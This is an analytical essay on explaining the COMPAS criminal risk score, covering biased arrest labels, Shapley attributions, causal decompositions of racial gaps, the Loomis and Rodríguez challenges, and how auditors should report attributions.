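The general re-arrest label mixes all these offences. ProPublica's regression samples contained 2,809 people with any new charge and 652 with a violent one, so evidence about violent crime applies to perhaps a quarter of the people labelled as re-arrested. For the rest, these studies don't establish the size of the bias in Broward County, and its direction could differ by offence.

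### Equal offending and unequal arrest

An invented example shows why faults of this kind are hard to detect. Two groups of equal size offend equally often, but an offence leads to an arrest 40 percent of the time in the first group and 60 percent in the second. Half of each group has committed ten offences and has an 80 percent chance of committing another within two years. The other half has committed five and has a 40 percent chance. For simplicity, everyone has the average number of arrests for their group and number of past offences.

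| | Past offences | Priors on record | Chance of a new offence | Chance of re-arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, frequent offender | 10 | 4 | 80% | 32% |
| First group, occasional offender | 5 | 2 | 40% | 16% |
| Second group, frequent offender | 10 | 6 | 80% | 48% |
| Second group, occasional offender | 5 | 3 | 40% | 24% |

The second group averages 4.5 priors and has a re-arrest rate of 36 percent, while the first averages 3 priors and has a rate of 24 percent. Although 60 percent of each group will reoffend, the prior count and the re-arrest label both exaggerate the second group's offending relative to the first group's by a factor of 1.5.

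A model trained to predict re-arrest can get the right chance of re-arrest in every row by multiplying the number of priors by 8 percentage points. Its predictions are correct on average within each group, and adding race doesn't improve them, so race gets a weight of zero. The same would hold on new data from the same place.

The attribution to priors looks equally sound, but it assigns an effect of policing to people's records. The average chance of re-arrest is 30 percent, so a frequent offender gets +18 points for priors in the second group and +2 in the first. The two have behaved in the same way and are equally likely to reoffend, so the 16-point difference comes from policing. With a cut-off of 20 percent, the model would also mark the second group's occasional offenders as higher risk, but not the first group's.

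The problem stays hidden because the prior count and the re-arrest label have the same fault. If the label recorded offences instead of re-arrests, each prior would correspond to 20 percentage points of risk in the first group and about 13 in the second. An analyst would see this difference and would need race, or some measure of policing, to correct for it.

Removing priors from the model wouldn't fix the label. A model with race as its only feature would predict 24 percent for the first group and 36 percent for the second, so the attribution would move from priors to race. A model with neither feature would predict 30 percent for everyone and couldn't separate frequent from occasional offenders. Mayson argues more generally that excluding inputs correlated with race is at best a superficial remedy.

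The model in the example would pass standard tests for predictive bias. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, and Recidivism*, examined race, a federal risk score and future arrests. According to ProPublica's summary, they used data on about 34,000 offenders and concluded that Black offenders' higher average scores were not due to bias. Flores and colleagues also tested COMPAS against re-arrest. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, observe that most such research effectively treats arrest as an unbiased measure of offending. If arrest is a biased measure, a score can pass the test because it reproduces that bias.

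In the corrected Broward County file, the re-arrest rate for Black defendants is about 1.4 times the rate for White defendants. Either unequal arrest or unequal offending alone could produce a ratio of that size, and the two can't be distinguished using only the priors and re-arrest columns. That would require a separate measure of offending, such as the self-reports some criminologists collect, and ProPublica's files don't have one.

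The bias could also be reversed for some offences, because Fogliato and colleagues found that the direction of the gap varied. If a robbery were more likely to lead to an arrest when the offender was White, a Black defendant with two robbery priors would on average have committed more robberies than a White defendant with two. A model trained on arrests would treat their records as equivalent.

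## Whether an important variable is a cause

Even if the Broward County records counted every offence correctly and every explanation method ranked the prior-offence count first, people could take "priors matter most" in three ways:

- Changing the recorded count would change the score.
- The person's past offences make future offences more likely.
- The person is to blame for the score.

Only the claim about changing the recorded count is about the model. Anyone who can run the model can test that claim by entering a different count. Some attributions support the claim better than others, because a conditional Shapley value can credit a feature the model ignores.

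The claim that past offences lead to future ones is about people. A criminal record might lead to new offences by causing someone to lose a job. But a drug problem might have caused both the old offences and the next one. In that case, sealing the record would lower the score without changing the person's behaviour. The attribution could be the same in both cases, because a model can predict well from an association alone.

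Blaming someone requires a moral judgement as well as facts. If age accounts for most of a 19-year-old's high score, the defendant is not at fault for being young. If police arrest one group more often than others for the same behaviour, part of a long record in that group results from policing rather than from what the person did.

### How often researchers confuse the model with the world

Researchers often publish claims about the world that rest on explanations of a model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers, mainly in business research, that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5 percent treated the explanations as evidence about how the features relate to the real outcome. The share was 16.1 percent among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54 percent among the rest.

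In a typical case, researchers wrote that a positive SHAP value means a variable promotes the outcome, when it means only that the variable raised the model's prediction. Some of the wordings Wang and colleagues list are less clearly wrong, such as one about a feature's importance "in predicting" an outcome, so a more lenient reader would probably have found a lower percentage.

Wang and colleagues also tested how often this reading is correct. They simulated 81 datasets with known relationships, trained models on them and compared the explanations with the truth. The explanations were often right on average but sometimes badly wrong, even when the model predicted well. The errors came mainly from correlation between features. In the Broward County data, age, race and priors are correlated and re-arrest is hard to predict, so it is risky to read an attribution as a fact about the world.

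One proposed check is whether equally accurate models give the same explanation. In the simulations supporting it, agreement between models was associated with correct explanations. The check would not reveal unequal arrest, though.

A feature can get a sizeable attribution even when it has no effect on the outcome. In an example from *cc-Shapley*, a measurement G rises with diabetes and with a factor C that has nothing to do with diabetes. High values of C get negative Shapley values because, when G is high, a high C may explain the reading, which makes diabetes less likely. Using C this way is valid for prediction, but anyone who took the attribution as causal would conclude that C protects against diabetes.

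Police patrols could play the same role as C. If arrests depend on both offending and patrols, among people with the same number of priors, those from heavily patrolled areas have probably offended less. A model that predicted actual offending would give patrols a negative attribution, even if patrols prevented no crime.

### Direct effects, indirect effects and mediators

Researchers usually study causes by drawing a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. A mediator is a variable on the path between a cause and its effect. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and the mediator stays the same. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when only the mediator changes, to the value it would have had if the cause had changed.

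*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) introduces these terms using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. In the usual causal graph, department choice is a mediator between sex and admission. Holding it fixed removes the indirect effect and leaves a direct effect near zero.

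Priors can work in the same way. Suppose that the average number of priors is 2 in one group and 3.5 in another, and that

score = 0.3 × priors

The average scores are 0.60 and 1.05, so the gap is 0.45. Assume for now that group membership causes the difference in priors, perhaps through policing or poverty. If a person's group changed but their priors stayed the same, the score would not change, so the direct effect is 0. If the number of priors rose from 2 to 3.5, the score would rise by 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, which is the indirect effect.

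A regression of the score on group alone gives group a coefficient of 0.45. Adding priors reduces that coefficient to 0 and gives priors a coefficient of 0.3. Both regressions are correct, but the second compares only people with equal numbers of priors, so it excludes group's effect on the score through priors, which is the full 0.45. The zero coefficient therefore doesn't show that group makes no difference.

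Controlling for a mediator can also make a difference appear where there is none. Suppose half of each group has a drug problem, which adds 1 point to the score but isn't recorded in the data.

| | Priors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First group, no drug problem | 1 | 0.3 |
| First group, drug problem | 3 | 1.9 |
| Second group, no drug problem | 3 | 0.9 |
| Second group, drug problem | 4 | 2.2 |

The groups still average 2 and 3.5 priors, and the gap between their average scores is still 0.45. But among people with three priors, the second group scores one point lower, although the formula doesn't use group. Among these people, everyone in the first group has a drug problem and no one in the second group does.

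ProPublica's regression controlled for priors but not for most of the questionnaire answers, so its race coefficient is not a reliable estimate of race's direct effect and could be too high or too low.

### The causal explanation formula

Even without a direct or indirect effect, two groups can differ because group membership and the outcome share a cause. This part of the gap is called spurious. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) derived a formula that divides an observed gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts by inserting two hypothetical averages between the two observed ones. The table applies the formula to the simple score of 0.3 × priors, under two assumptions about why the groups' records differ.

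| Average score | Group membership causes the difference | A shared cause produces it |
|---|---|---|
| A. First group as it is | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B. Second group, had its members belonged to the first | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| C. The same, but with the records they really have | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| D. Second group as it is | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Spurious part (B − A) | 0 | 0.45 |
| Indirect part (C − B) | 0.45 | 0 |
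| Direct part (D − C) | 0 | 0 |

The three parts always add up to D − A, the observed gap. Rows A and D come from the data. Rows B and C are counterfactual, so they depend on the causal graph. In the right-hand column, the shared cause might be birthplace, which can be related to race through segregation and affect how often police make arrests. The two columns would produce identical data, so no regression on group, priors and score could distinguish them.

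The order of the steps matters when a score treats the groups differently. If each prior added 0.3 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, the gap would be 0.80. Changing the records first gives an indirect effect of 0.45 and a direct effect of 0.35. Changing the treatment first gives an indirect effect of 0.60 and a direct effect of 0.20. Both splits are valid, so researchers who publish a direct effect should state whose records they held fixed.

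### Race, sex and age as causes of re-arrest

In October 2026, Xiong and Gao, in *Technical Report*, applied a causal method to the re-arrest label. In their graph, race, sex and age band affect re-arrest both directly and through two mediators, the number of priors and the charge degree. They fitted models for these relationships and used them to simulate people, each with random numbers representing everything not in the graph.

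To measure the importance of age, they redrew each simulated person's age, kept the person's race, sex and random numbers, and worked out the priors, charge and re-arrest outcome again. The importance score is

variance of (outcome − outcome with a new age) / variance of (outcome − outcome of an unrelated person)

The score for age is 0 if age never matters and 1 if only age matters. Age scored 0.128, race 0.050 and sex 0.034. If the simulated outcomes are yes-or-no values and about 45 percent are yes, redrawing age changes the outcome for roughly 6 people in 100, and redrawing race changes it for 2 or 3. All three features together scored 0.166, so most of the variation comes from other factors.

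Xiong and Gao also fitted the models separately within each age band.

| | Under 25 | 25 to 45 | Over 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.100 |
| Sex | 0.103 | 0.019 | 0.026 |

Xiong and Gao conclude that race matters more with age and that sex matters most among the young. The result for race is suggestive at best, because they give no intervals for sampling error in the scores and the supporting regression is inconclusive. Among men, the gap in log-odds of re-arrest between Black and White defendants was 0.40 in the middle age band and 0.60 over 45, but the difference between those gaps had a p-value of 0.19. They also tried all 24 possible reference groups for that regression and kept the one with the most significant coefficients, which makes its p-values harder to trust.

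Removing a mediator from the graph changed the overall scores, and so did replacing the flexible models with linear ones.

| | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 0.128 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Without charge degree | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Without priors | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.031 |
| Without priors or charge degree | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| Full graph, linear models | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

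When priors are left out of the graph, age's lead over race shrinks from 0.079 to 0.018. One likely reason is that being older lowers the chance of re-arrest directly but raises it through a longer record. As an invented example, suppose that making 100 people older directly prevents 15 re-arrests and, through longer records, adds 5 among the others. All 20 changes appear when priors are in the graph, but only the net reduction of 10 appears when they are left out.

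Race's score rose slightly, from 0.050 to 0.056, when all the paths were merged into one. With exact models, merging could only lower a feature's score or leave it the same, since opposite changes cancel. The rise therefore probably comes from errors in the fitted models, and differences of that size mean little. The drop to 0.004 with linear models matters more, because it shows that the claim that race accounts for about 5 percent of the variation depends on the type of model, although age still ranks first and race second.

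The simulation also draws race and age independently, although Black defendants in the records tend to be younger. The simulated racial groups all have the same mix of ages, so the score for race leaves out the part of the racial gap that is associated with age. The method comes from *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024), which assumes that the random influences on different variables are independent. Keeping the association between race and age would require a different graph, with an arrow between them or a variable that affects both.

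*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) uses a graph for COMPAS that allows race to be associated with age and sex. It estimates that the re-arrest rate for White defendants is 2.6 percentage points lower than the rate would be if everyone in the sample were White, and that age accounts for 2.2 of those points. The effect of omitting these associations may therefore be modest for re-arrest, but it would probably be larger for the COMPAS score, which depends heavily on age.

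### Bounds on causes of the COMPAS score

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) divided gaps in the COMPAS score itself into direct, indirect and spurious parts. They allowed for unmeasured causes, which usually leave the data consistent with many different effects, so they calculated a range instead of a single number.

The researchers reduced every variable to two values, including race (African-American or not), age (under or over 30) and the score (above 5 or not). They then used a search algorithm called FCI to look for graphs that fit the pattern of associations in the data. They ruled out arrows that made no sense, such as one from priors to race, and chose one graph. They sampled thousands of complete causal models that fit both the graph and the data, calculated the effects in each, and reported the range that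 held the middle 95 percent.

| Percentage points | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American compared with others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30 compared with under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men compared with women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

(For age, Rho and colleagues list the direct effect of becoming younger. The table reverses its sign so that the parts add up to the observed gap.)

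Both effects of race are set to zero by the graph, not estimated, because it has no path of arrows from race to the score. The whole gap of 25.4 points must then be spurious. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) states the general rule that an effect is zero whenever the graph lacks the matching kind of path. The range for race therefore adds little to the observed gap. Rho and colleagues still regard a spurious gap as unfair when an algorithm produces it, because the algorithm may be inferring something like a person's postcode and using it against Black defendants.

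The zero for sex is hard to reconcile with the positive coefficient for women in ProPublica's regression. Either the graph is missing an arrow or an unmeasured cause is involved.

The result for age has the expected sign, but it is fragile. The direct effect of changing age from under 30 to over 30 had bounds of −23.5 and +0.1 points. A version averaged over everyone had bounds of −0.4 and +9.8, a mostly positive range. Alone, these bounds would be weak evidence that age lowers the score. The lower edge that Rudin and colleagues found in the raw scores is much better evidence, and it does not depend on a causal graph of race, age and priors.

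### What survives a change of graph

Other researchers used a different causal graph and reached different conclusions about race. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) treats age and sex as associated with race but not caused by it. It reports a direct effect of race on Northpointe's predictions and an indirect effect on the true outcome. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also found a direct effect on Northpointe's score, but its estimate of the direct effect on re-arrest was not distinguishable from zero. A small minority of defendants accounted for the effect on the score.

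The software could produce these direct effects without using race, because "direct" means only that an effect bypasses the mediators in the graph. Any influence of race through the unseen questionnaire answers therefore counts as direct here, but it would be indirect if the graph included the full questionnaire.

How the racial gap in COMPAS scores splits into direct and spurious parts depends on the graph. In Rho and colleagues' graph, the whole gap is spurious, while the other two papers find a direct effect. Xiong and Gao's graph rules out any spurious association between race and re-arrest, because race has no causes in that graph and shares none with any other variable.

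The observed gap doesn't depend on the choice of causal graph, because it is calculated directly from the data. The ranking of age, race and sex as causes of re-arrest also stays the same, at least across the four graphs that Xiong and Gao tried. But this is a narrow test, because all four graphs treat those features as independent starting points.

Using an algorithm to choose the graph wouldn't settle the matter. *Causal Humility* (2026) applied three search algorithms, including FCI, to a well-known salary dataset and got three substantially different graphs. It warns that finding no path from race under one set of assumptions is much weaker than showing that race has no influence. Rho and colleagues also say that another algorithm could have given them a somewhat different graph.

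### Whether race can be a cause at all

All these ways of splitting the racial gap depend on what would have happened to the same people if they had been of another race. Some statisticians doubt that this makes sense, a doubt Donald Rubin and Paul Holland expressed as "No causation without manipulation". The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose graphs most of this research uses, replies that we can reason about the effects of a change even if we can't make it in practice.

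Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the problem is more than practical. A causal graph requires modularity, which means that each mechanism can change while the others stay the same. They argue that social categories don't work like that, using religion as an example. Belief in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is, not an effect of being Catholic in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. One Catholic may skip Mass, but if all Catholics gave up Mass for a Saturday service at a temple, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. Holding such features fixed therefore doesn't isolate the effect of being Catholic.

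They make the same argument about sex at Berkeley. The graph treats sex as a bodily trait that causes people to choose certain departments. In their view, the social link between men and mathematics is part of what sex means as a social category, so it can't serve as a separate mediator. The argument also applies to criminal records. If frequent police stops and long records are part of what it means to be Black in the United States, comparing Black and White defendants with equal numbers of priors does not isolate race.

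Kohler-Hausmann also concludes in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that a causal test alone can't detect discrimination, because to call an act discriminatory is to judge it as well as describe it. Detecting it also requires an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of fair treatment.

Marcellesi (2013) argues in *Is Race a Cause?* that race is a cause. He says that the case against this view rests on two false premises, and that nobody can explain racial discrimination without assuming the view is true.

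Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, offers a more limited defence. In one experiment, researchers sent employers similar résumés with stereotypically Black or White names and counted the replies. They changed a signal of race rather than anyone's race, and the test worked because names carry information about race outside the experiment. Weinberger compares this with the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see how far the offers fall. The value of authenticity is a social convention, but we can still measure its effect.

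Weinberger accepts that the objection succeeds in some cases. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. He lost his job because of his sex if we compare him with a woman married to a man, but not if we compare him with a woman married to a woman. The right comparison depends on what we include in the category of sex and on why the law protects it, and no experiment can decide that. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) has since examined research that studies perceived race instead of race itself.

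Weinberger's defence applies well to employers, judges and police officers, who can notice a person's race and react to it. It applies less well to COMPAS, because changing the race on a file would not change the score. Race could influence the score only through proxies, and Weinberger sets that kind of discrimination aside as a harder problem.

We can use the mediator example without settling this dispute. If the second group averaged 2 priors instead of 3.5, its average score would fall by 0.45. This claim is about a change in records, not in anyone's race, and anyone with the formula can check it. It doesn't show why the records differ or whether the people who have them are to blame.

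## Attributions in court and in fairness audits

Eric Loomis, in Wisconsin, and Glenn Rodríguez, in New York, both challenged their COMPAS results. Loomis wanted to know whether being a man had raised his score, and Rodríguez wanted to know how much one wrong answer on his form had raised his. They could have worked this out from COMPAS's formula, but not from a list of its most important features. Having the formula might not have changed either outcome.

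### Eric Loomis and the Wisconsin warnings

Wisconsin charged Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The judge ruled out probation, citing the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. He was sentenced to six years of confinement followed by five years of supervision.

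In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process because he could not check its secret formula, the score described groups rather than him, and it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

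The court required any presentence report containing COMPAS scores to warn the judge that:

- the company treats its weights and calculations as trade secrets;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
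- the developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

These warnings give judges reasons for caution but no way to tell how far to discount a particular score. Justice Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. The legal blog Written Description (2017) recounts that the US Supreme Court asked the Solicitor General for the federal government's views. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without deciding whether it was right.

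The Wisconsin court did have something like a list of important features, taken from Northpointe's guide. According to the guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors such as criminal associates and substance abuse. That description leaves out age, although the general score depends strongly on it according to the reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues. Loomis's COMPAS report also showed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 earlier arrests. The court reasoned that he could check the answers for mistakes, but he couldn't tell which mistakes would matter to his score.

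A better list of attributions would not have settled the argument about sex either, because an entry reading "sex: minor" would fit both sides' accounts. Loomis argued that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The State said that the assessment was the same for men and women, and that the software then ranked each person against a norm group of their own sex. If the State was right, the interventional Shapley value for sex would be zero for the raw score but could be nonzero for the decile, because sex affected only the choice of norm group. The direction of any effect on the decile is also in doubt. If men in the norm groups have higher raw scores than women, ranking Loomis among men would have given him a lower decile than a woman with the same answers.

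With the formula, Loomis could have entered his answers twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and compared the results. That might not have shortened his sentence, because the trial judge said it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. It also would not have answered his objection to being sentenced on group data, which is an objection to using such predictions at all.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

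Rodríguez went to prison for his part, at 16, in a fatal armed robbery. Twenty-six years later, in July 2016, New York's parole board turned him down, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), the lawyer Rebecca Wexler describes how Rodríguez traced the score to his evaluator's mistaken "yes" on question 19, about whether the prisoner appears to have a significant discipline problem.

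Rodríguez worked out how much his answer to question 19 mattered by comparing forms with other prisoners. One man's form matched his on everything except that question. Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 when staff reassessed him and changed only that answer, from yes to no. The same change might have moved Rodríguez's score by a different amount, but the comparison showed that the error was probably serious. Anyone with access to the software could have checked directly by entering Rodríguez's own form twice, once with each answer.

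Published rankings of COMPAS features would not have helped Rodríguez, because they mostly concern recidivism and the board had cited misconduct. Even a correct attribution for his own misconduct score could have understated the effect of the error on his form. Suppose, with partly invented figures, that the score is a simple sum, a yes to question 19 adds 7 points, and 40 percent of prisoners have a yes. The average prisoner then gets 2.8 points from the question, so an attribution that compares Rodríguez with the average gives his answer 7 − 2.8 = 4.2 points. But correcting his answer would lower his score by 7 points. He needed an attribution that compared his score with the score he would have had on a corrected form.

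With the formula, he could have avoided the search, but he also needed the prison to correct the form. In September 2016 the rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change. No new assessment followed, and the prisoner filed a formal complaint without success. He went before the board again in January 2017 with the same score, and this time the board granted him parole.

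### The case for a published rule

Rudin and colleagues would replace secret scores with published models that are short enough to check by hand. They cite research in which simple models based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as complex ones on several datasets, including the Broward County records. They also point out that many such non-proprietary tools already exist for pretrial release and parole decisions. Justice Abrahamson cited a separate study of parole risk in which four variables (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

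The short rule given by Rudin and colleagues shows what defendants could learn from a published model. It predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three priors, so Loomis, with 12 earlier arrests, would know that being a man made no difference. At 21 or 22, two priors are enough, so a 21-year-old whose file wrongly lists two instead of one could see that the mistake changes the prediction. People could also see the rule's oddities, such as that it predicts an arrest for a man of 19 with a clean record but not for a man of 18 with the same record. Rudin and colleagues offer the rule as an example of a model that people can criticise because they can see what it computes, and they do not recommend using it.

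Publication would help judges too. The law professor Brandon Garrett pointed out that the Wisconsin court let judges discount COMPAS, although judges understand the calculation no better than the defence does. Rudin and colleagues add that judges who don't know how many points a defendant got for age or criminal history can't weigh other facts, such as a new drug treatment programme, on the same scale.

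Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) describes Stevenson and Slobogin's estimate that about 60 percent of the COMPAS violent score is attributable to age. The estimate comes from a surrogate model, so it is only a rough guide to the formula. Still, a judge who regards youth as a reason for leniency would want to know whether a young defendant's high score came mostly from being young. Publishing a model does not by itself reduce the weight it gives to age. All seven public tools that Stevenson and Slobogin reviewed gave youth at least as much weight as criminal history.

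In a comment on Rudin and colleagues' article, Chouldechova objected that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to find in a simple model than in a secret one. Rudin and colleagues replied that in many real cases it would be much easier to find in a simple model. Chouldechova's objection seems right for the prior-offence count, at least, because a published rule that shows how much each prior counts still doesn't show how many of those priors resulted from heavier policing.

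### Trade secrets and needs assessments

The usual defence of secrecy is that companies will not invest in a tool if rivals can copy it. Rudin and colleagues accept that years of research went into COMPAS, but argue that academics would build equally accurate models at no cost to the justice system. Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, argues that criminal courts should not recognise any privilege for trade secrets. In her magazine article, she proposes letting the defence examine the software under a protective order, which forbids them to share the information. Judges already issue such orders in civil lawsuits.

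Wexler's best evidence comes from DNA analysis software. The developer of one program, TrueAllele, told courts that disclosing its source code could ruin his company. Its main rival, STRmix, gives defendants access under a protective order and claims 54 percent of the US market. STRmix's success makes the prediction of ruin less believable, though it doesn't prove that disclosure is always harmless. A protective order would have suited Loomis, who had a lawyer and an expert witness. It would be less useful to a prisoner preparing for a parole hearing alone, and it would not let outside researchers check the tool.

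Another reply is that COMPAS does more than predict reoffending. equivant says such tools assess offenders' needs as much as their risks. A rule based on age and priors can't identify who needs drug treatment, so a longer questionnaire may have a purpose even if it doesn't improve the prediction. But an agency could publish a short risk rule and assess needs separately. Loomis did not object to the needs part of his report.

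Rudin and colleagues also question whether a needs assessment requires every item, such as which of a person's family members have committed crimes or have a drug addiction. They would rather ask people directly whether treatment might help them. In *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, Karp (2023) argues that agencies should not score attitudes and associations until the scores are sound, lawful and more useful than a written account.

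### Whether judges are any easier to explain

Judges' reasoning can also be opaque, which is why Rudin and colleagues oppose abolishing risk scores altogether. They worry that judges would be more biased and less consistent without data.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) tested how far simple rules can reproduce judges' decisions. It used 22,361 bail rulings by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case the magistrate decided whether to grant a personal bond, which lets a person go without paying bail first. For each magistrate, the researchers listed the small decision trees that reproduced the rulings nearly as well as the best tree. After they set aside the rulings that all these trees got wrong, a small tree matched between 75 and 100 percent of the rest, depending on the magistrate.

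Manchanda and colleagues conclude that the magistrates generally behave algorithmically. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of the cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would be right that often overall. Setting aside the rulings that the trees got wrong also raises the accuracy. Those rulings made up 2 to 33 percent of each magistrate's cases. When the researchers read the files for a sample of these rulings, every one involved a recording error, charges from outside the county or details missing from the database.

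The inconsistency between magistrates is the more important finding. Similar cases got the same ruling 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate heard them, but only about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates did. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The matched cases were probably not typical, since two rulings picked at random from the full dataset would agree about 71 percent of the time. Even so, the gap between 76 and 55 percent suggests that a defendant's chances depend heavily on who hears the case.

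This is a good argument against trusting unaided judgement, but it gives little reason to use a secret score, because a magistrate who considers one adds a second step that the defendant can't examine. A judge can at least give reasons, which a higher court can review. The decision trees have the same limitation as surrogate models of COMPAS, since they can match a magistrate's rulings without using the magistrate's reasons.

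### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor who asks only whether a model is biased could get conflicting answers, because "biased" can refer to several properties. Questions about a specific property have more definite answers.

| Question | Quantity that answers it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model read race? | Number of outputs that change when only the race entry changes | The model and a set of records |
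| Does it carry race through proxies? | Gap between the groups' average outputs, divided among the features | The model, records and each person's race |
| Do errors fall unequally? | False positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value in each group | Scores, outcomes and each person's race |
| Would another equally good model treat this person differently? | Share of the good models that mark the person as higher risk | Training data and many models |

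To test whether the model uses race, the auditor should change the race entry on every record and run the model again. If no output changes for any record or realistic combination of features, race has no direct effect on the model's output for the people it is likely to assess. Testing one person is not enough, because a model could use race only for defendants under 25. An average attribution of zero is not enough either, because positive and negative values can cancel.

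To look for proxies for race, an auditor can compare the racial groups' average interventional attributions for age, priors and the other inputs. A conditional Shapley value for race is less useful here because it doesn't identify the proxy. Neither method shows why the groups differ in age or criminal record, or whether using those features is fair.

An auditor can't use attributions of the score to determine whether error rates differ between groups, because the calculation doesn't use what people later did. The auditor has to compare scores with outcomes, and should report the positive predictive value as well as the false positive and false negative rates, since ProPublica and Northpointe reached opposite conclusions by emphasising different measures. Any bias in the re-arrest label affects all of these figures.

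Explaining the model in use can't show how another, similarly accurate model would treat the same person. To find out, the auditor has to train other models and state the accuracy tolerance used to select them.

### One model, two truthful results for race

Suppose an agency assesses 1,000 defendants, 400 Black and 600 White, with a rule that uses only age and priors. The rule marks 240 of the Black defendants (60 percent) and 180 of the White defendants (30 percent) as higher risk, or 42 percent overall. Two consultants audit the rule. Each calculates Shapley values, treating race as one feature and age and priors together as the other.

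The first consultant uses interventional values. Changing a person's race never changes the rule's output, so the attribution for race is zero for everyone, and the consultant reports it as zero.

The second consultant uses conditional values. If race comes first, the expected output for a Black defendant rises from 0.42 to 0.60. If race comes after age and priors, it adds nothing, because age and priors already determine the output. The average of the two orders is

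½ × (0.60 − 0.42) + ½ × 0 = +0.09

For a White defendant, the same calculation gives ½ × (0.30 − 0.42) = −0.06. The second report says "race: positive" for Black defendants.

Both statements are true, but a reader could easily take "race: zero" to mean that the rule treats the groups alike, although it marks Black defendants at twice the rate of the other group, or take "race: positive" to mean that the rule uses race. Here, the second consultant's figure is half the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate, so the report would be clearer if it gave the rates themselves. The second consultant could also get "race: zero" by averaging over all 1,000 people, because 400 × 0.09 and 600 × −0.06 add up to zero.

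The attributions would stay the same whatever the defendants did next. Suppose these were the outcomes:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Marked higher risk, new charge | 150 | 110 |
| Marked higher risk, no new charge | 90 | 70 |
| Not marked, new charge | 50 | 100 |
| Not marked, no new charge | 110 | 320 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 18% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 48% |
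| Positive predictive value | 63% | 61% |

The rule makes 310 mistakes in total. Another rule might make 314 but classify 130 people differently, removing the higher-risk label from 70 people and giving it to 60 others. One in six of the 420 people the first rule labels as higher risk would then have that label only because the agency chose that rule over an almost equally accurate one.

A useful audit would report in plain words that the rule does not use race as an input, that it marks Black defendants twice as often because of their ages and records, that its false positive rate is much higher for them, and that a similar rule would clear 70 of the people this one marks. Sarpong and Commey also warn that developers can make explanations that hide a model's use of race, so an auditor should test the model directly.

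### A checklist for reporting attributions

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed ten things that any study using feature attributions should state. The right-hand column applies them to the two consultants.

| | What to state | In the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training and the output explained | The agency's rule and its yes-or-no mark |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and how results are grouped or displayed | Race; age and priors together; positive and negative values kept |
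| 3 | The baseline | All 1,000 defendants |
| 4 | How the method treats missing features | Interventional for one consultant, conditional for the other |
| 5 | Which paths or subsets of features it uses | Both possible orders |
| 6 | Which axioms the method satisfies | The Shapley axioms, applied to two different value functions |
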